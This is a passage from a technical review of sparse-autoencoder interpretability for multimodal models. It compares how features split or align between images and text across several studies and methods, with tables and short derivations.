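Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, give counts for another multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They had language models summarize the image regions and the text on which each feature fired, then compare the two summaries. The table shows their results for an ordinary TopK SAE. The last column is the product of the two before it.

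| Layer | Features with both summaries | Share of these that match | Matching features overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% |

Most features fire on both images and text, but only a fifth to a quarter seem to mean the same thing in both. Counting the features that fire on both would therefore greatly overstate how consistent the features are. For example, one feature in a modified SAE from the same study fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire".

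Unlike in LLaVA-Next, the share of matches doesn't rise with depth. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is hard to say why. The percentages could also be too high, because any positive similarity score counted as a match, or too low, because a poor summary could hide a real match. This second problem affects all label-based scores.

### Features for one input type in joint embedding models

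The most detailed work on how features split by modality uses joint embedding models such as CLIP. Its results may not hold for language models, because only joint embedding models are trained directly to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

One might expect a model trained to match images with captions to use the same features for both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found otherwise. They trained SAEs on images and captions from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each feature they computed a modality score,

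$$m_i = \frac{\bar f_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar f_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar f_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average activity on each input type. A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on captions scores 0, and one that is equally active on both scores 0.5.

In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Weighting features by their activity made this even clearer, so the split isn't limited to rare features. It also isn't an accident of one training run, because across five SAEs for SigLIP 2 with different seeds, the 512 most active features had an average similarity of 0.92 to their counterparts, although the average for all 4,096 features was only 0.16. Changing the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5 changed how many features of each type the SAE learned, but the most active ones stayed much the same.

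Features for different input types can still be related. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for pairs with a high bridge score:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i^{\,\text{image}}\, f_j^{\,\text{text}}\bigr]\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The first factor is the average product of feature $i$'s activity on an image and feature $j$'s activity on the matching caption. The second is the cosine similarity of their directions. The score is high when the two features tend to be active on matching pairs and point in similar directions. For instance, one feature for pictures of surfboards is linked to several features for related descriptions. These links show how the model can match images with captions without features shared by both. They don't show that two linked features stand for the same concept, since a feature for pictures of surfboards could be linked to one for captions about waves just because the two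 often appear together.

The researchers also noticed that many features fire on only one input type even though their directions barely distinguish images from captions. They suggest that TopK's cut-off causes this. Suppose a feature scores 1.0 on both a photograph and its caption. If the lowest score that TopK keeps is 0.9 for the photograph and 1.1 for the caption, the feature fires only on the photograph. In this case the SAE creates the split, even though the model represents the concept the same way for both inputs.

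### Measuring the difference in direction

A split can also reflect a real difference in the model if a concept has one direction in images and another in captions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors, so that neither had to fit both. They then looked for an image feature and a text feature that tended to be active on matching images and captions, and computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their directions.

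They did this for CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. Pairs of features with more strongly correlated activity tended to be closer in direction. But even for pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or higher, the typical distance was well above zero. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

Correlated activity has the same weakness as the bridge score, because different concepts can occur together. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared features for 65 object categories that people had marked in photographs. For each category, they selected the image feature that best separated pictures with the object from pictures without it. They selected a text feature in the same way, using captions that did or didn't mention the object. The mean cosine distance between the image and text features for each category was 0.511.

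Some of this distance could come from the selection. People mark a dog in the background of a picture, but a caption may not mention it, so the best image feature and the best text feature may cover slightly different things. Some could be noise from SAE training. To estimate this noise, the researchers trained two SAEs per input type with different seeds and compared pairs of features whose activity correlated at 0.6 or higher.

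| Features compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image and image, different seeds | 0.17 |
| Text and text, different seeds | 0.17 |
| Image and text | 0.56 |
| Image and text, both among the 10% most stable | 0.34 |
| Image and text, both among the 5% most stable | 0.27 |

Noise therefore explains only part of the difference between images and text. The last two rows suggest that a distance of about 0.5 is too high for the features an SAE learns most reliably. Their distance may be lower because their directions contain less noise, or because they tend to represent common concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that a common concept contributes more to the similarity of matching pairs, so CLIP's training should align its two directions more closely than those of a rare one.

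### Why reconstruction favors two features

An SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and one feature can't accurately reconstruct two different directions. Let $\phi$ be a concept's direction in images and $\psi$ its direction in captions, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $\rho$. The best single direction for both, if they are equally common and strong, lies halfway between them:

$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi \rVert}, \qquad w \cdot \phi = w \cdot \psi = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

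A cosine distance of 0.511 means that $\rho = 0.489$, so the shared direction has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.7445} \approx 0.863$ with each of the originals. The feature can rebuild only the part of $\phi$ that lies along $w$. That part has a squared length of about 0.745, so the share lost is

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2} \approx 26\%$$

Two separate features would lose no information. They also wouldn't need more activity, because an image activates only one of them and a caption only the other. The only drawback is that they would take up an extra place in the dictionary.

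Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified SAE that keeps one active feature per input. If the dictionary has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, and two concepts are almost never present at once, the best solution gives every image direction and every text direction its own feature, so successful training splits features by modality.

A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, and it merges those that are close together, regardless of what they mean. If the image directions for dogs and wolves have a cosine of 0.8, merging them loses 10% of the squared length of each, compared with 26% for merging the image and text directions for dogs. The SAE would therefore be more likely to learn a feature for pictures of dogs and wolves than one for dogs in both pictures and captions.

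The proof also applies to inputs other than images. Yoo and colleagues found that the assistant direction in Qwen3-32B had a cosine of 0.911 between English and Spanish, but 0.378 between English and Swahili. One shared feature would lose about 4% of the squared length for English and Spanish and 31% for English and Swahili. A large dictionary might therefore have a separate feature for Swahili, even if nothing went wrong in training. The same reasoning would apply to a multimodal language model at any layer where image and text tokens represent a concept with different directions.

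### Rewarding or forcing shared activity

The most direct remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards an image and its caption for activating the same features. Lee and colleagues analyzed two such terms for a single concept. With the one called Iso-Energy alignment, the best solution changes abruptly when the term's weight passes

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For $\rho = 0.489$, this switching point is about 0.69. Below it, the SAE still learns two separate features despite the extra term. Above it, the SAE learns the halfway direction and loses 26% of the squared length. The other term, a group-sparse penalty, has a similar switching point, but if its weight is much too high, the best solution is for neither feature to fire. With either term, the shared feature is a compromise imposed by training, and the model does not use that direction for images or for captions.

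Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, avoid the compromise by giving each input type its own encoder and decoder. A feature then has one direction for images and another for captions, and only the choice of active features is shared. If $h^s$ lists the encoder's scores for input type $s$, the method adds the scores together and keeps the features with the highest totals:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Bigl(\sum_s h^s,\; k\Bigr)$$

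Suppose a bridge feature scores 3 on a photograph and 0.5 on its caption, while a fog feature scores 1 on the photograph and 2 on the caption. The totals are 3.5 for bridge and 3 for fog. With $k = 1$, the bridge feature is active on both the photograph and the caption, even though the caption alone would have activated the fog feature.

A second part of the method trains the features active on one input to reconstruct the other. The researchers tested both parts on three sets of vectors for the same pictures: CLIP's image vectors, CLIP's caption vectors, and vectors from DINO, a model that takes only images. For each feature in each set, they collected the human labels of the 50 pictures that activated it most, then computed how much these labels overlapped between sets.

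| Choice of active features | Trained to reconstruct the other inputs | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 0.80 |
| Shared | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |

The shared choice of active features accounts for most of the gain, but it also makes the overlap hard to interpret, because the photograph helps determine which features are active on its caption. An overlap of 0.80 therefore doesn't show that the caption alone would activate the same features, which matters for a monitor that reads typed requests with no photograph. Also, one of the three comparisons is between two image models.

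Reconstruction across input types provides better evidence. Using a caption's feature activity to rebuild the matching CLIP image vector explained 51% of the variance with a shared choice of active features and 23% with separate choices. The shared choice made it harder to rebuild CLIP's vectors from their own feature activity, with the variance explained falling from 73% to 66% for images and from 87% to 73% for captions. But for DINO's vectors, it rose from 7% to 69%. SPARC forces the same features to fire for both inputs and trains them to carry information that the inputs share. This is useful for comparing models, but it can't show whether CLIP itself would have used shared features.

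### Structured SAEs and the monosemanticity score

Liao and colleagues take a less direct approach in Qwen2.5-VL. They use a structured SAE to make each feature's response to images tidier, without requiring images and text to activate the same features. They hope that a feature with a clear visual meaning will also match its text better.

The method divides each picture into regions, grouping patches that are close together and that attend strongly to each other. Two penalties then act on the features:

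- One discourages a feature from being active in several regions. A feature with an activity of 1 in each of two regions has a penalty of $(1+1)^2 = 4$, while two features active in one region each have a total of 2.
- The other encourages the patches within a region to share features. One feature with an activity of 1 on all four patches of a region has a penalty of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features active on one patch each have a total of 4.

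The features followed the regions more closely. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-fitting region rose from 0.52 to 0.59. The penalties partly train for this overlap, since the researchers used the same kind of regions in training and in the test. The SAE used about 180 to 215 active features per token instead of 256, and still explained more than 99% of the variance.

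The effect on consistency between images and text is less clear. Among features with both an image and a text summary, the share with matching summaries rose by 1 to 4 percentage points at every layer. But far fewer features had both summaries. At layer 10, for example, the share fell from 77% to 48%. The share of all summarized features that match, found by multiplying these two rates, rose from 23% to 24% at layer 5 but fell from 25% to 18% at layer 10, from 22% to 14% at layer 15 and from 20% to 18% at layer 20. The higher match rate may come partly from poorly matched features no longer responding to one input type. Any matches that remain are discovered, because nothing in the training rewards them.

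Liao and colleagues also report the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues developed for vision-language models. A separate model turns the inputs that activate a feature into vectors, and the score measures how close those vectors are. To illustrate with a plain average of cosine similarities, suppose a feature fires on two photographs of bridges and one of a cat, and the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, but it would be 0.8 without the cat. The score doesn't need a description of the feature, unlike a label-based score.

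With the structured SAE, features that fire on both input types scored slightly higher on images (0.52 instead of 0.49 at layer 15) and on text (0.88 instead of 0.87). Liao and colleagues computed the image and text scores separately, so the scores don't show whether a feature means the same thing in both. For example, a feature that fired only on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire" could score well on both. The researchers take the lower image scores as a sign that visual concepts are harder to separate. Supporting that conclusion would require a baseline for each input type, because two random captions may be more similar to each other than two random pictures.

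### Matching features afterwards

Lee and colleagues propose leaving the two dictionaries separate and linking them after training. They compute the correlation between each image feature's activity and each text feature's activity on matching image-text pairs. The Hungarian algorithm, which Paulo and Belrose used to compare SAEs trained with different seeds, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Linking the features doesn't change their directions, so it adds no reconstruction error.

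The table compares the methods, each with the same total number of SAE parameters, on vectors from a small version of CLIP. Retrieval is how often the correct caption ranked first when the researchers searched with an image, using only feature activity. The last column shows the number of object categories, out of 65, whose best image feature and best text feature were linked to each other or, in a shared SAE, were the same feature.

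| Method | Reconstruction error | Retrieval | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 16 |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy alignment | 0.091 | 4.7% | 18 |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 29 |

Matching afterwards does best in every column, and more of its features scored highly on monosemanticity. But it still failed to link the best features for 36 of the 65 categories. A shared SAE with the group-sparse penalty did better, however, when feature activity was used to classify pictures by comparing them with class names. Its accuracy was 26.6% on the small CLIP model, against 25.1% for matching afterwards, and 53.9% against 42.4% on a larger OpenCLIP model.

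The links are mostly discovered, not created by training, because neither SAE saw the other's inputs. But the algorithm pairs as many features as it can, even when nothing in the other dictionary represents the same concept. A minimum correlation would remove the weakest links, but not links between features for different things that often occur together. The method also needs many images with matching captions. Someone building an alarm could monitor both features in a linked pair, but would have to check that they represent the same concept.

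A more flexible method, which rotates one whole set of feature activities to fit the other, found the right caption 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one links in the same test. But the rotation mixes features together, so it doesn't show which image feature corresponds to which text feature.

### Building sparsity into the model

The remaining option is to change the model so that its own vectors are sparse, which makes a separate SAE unnecessary. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed CLIP's training by enlarging the final vector to 55,296 numbers and applying ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each number acts as a feature, and about 0.7% of them are above zero for a typical input.

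Training strongly pushes such a model to share features between images and captions. CLIP's training rewards high cosine similarity for matching pairs, and two vectors without negative numbers can be similar only if they share active features. If an image activates features 1 and 2 and its caption activates features 2 and 3, all at strength 1, the cosine is 0.5, entirely from feature 2. If they had no feature in common, the cosine would be 0. In ordinary CLIP, an image feature and a text feature with different directions can still contribute to the similarity if the directions partly align.

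The change caused little loss of accuracy. Sparse CLIP averaged 75.6% over six tests of image classification, and an ordinary CLIP model of the same size averaged 75.1%. Sparse CLIP did worse at finding the right caption for a picture (59.9% against 62.7%) and the right picture for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). The researchers suspect that it focuses on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test often mention several.

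Another measure, clarity, is the average similarity between the pictures that activate a feature. On ImageNet, Sparse CLIP scored 0.549 and an SAE for ordinary CLIP scored 0.519. Both are modest gains over the dataset's baseline of 0.485, although Sparse CLIP's gain is nearly twice as large. The comparison is less even because the SAE came from a smaller CLIP model. Clarity also covers only images, not text.

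Training forces Sparse CLIP itself to share features between images and text, so a shared feature is part of how the model matches them, whereas a shared SAE feature may exist only in the SAE's description of a model. Sparse CLIP's method requires training a model from scratch, in this case on 2.2 billion captioned images, and can't be added to an existing one. Its results don't show whether ordinary CLIP, or a language model that takes images, shares features in the same way.
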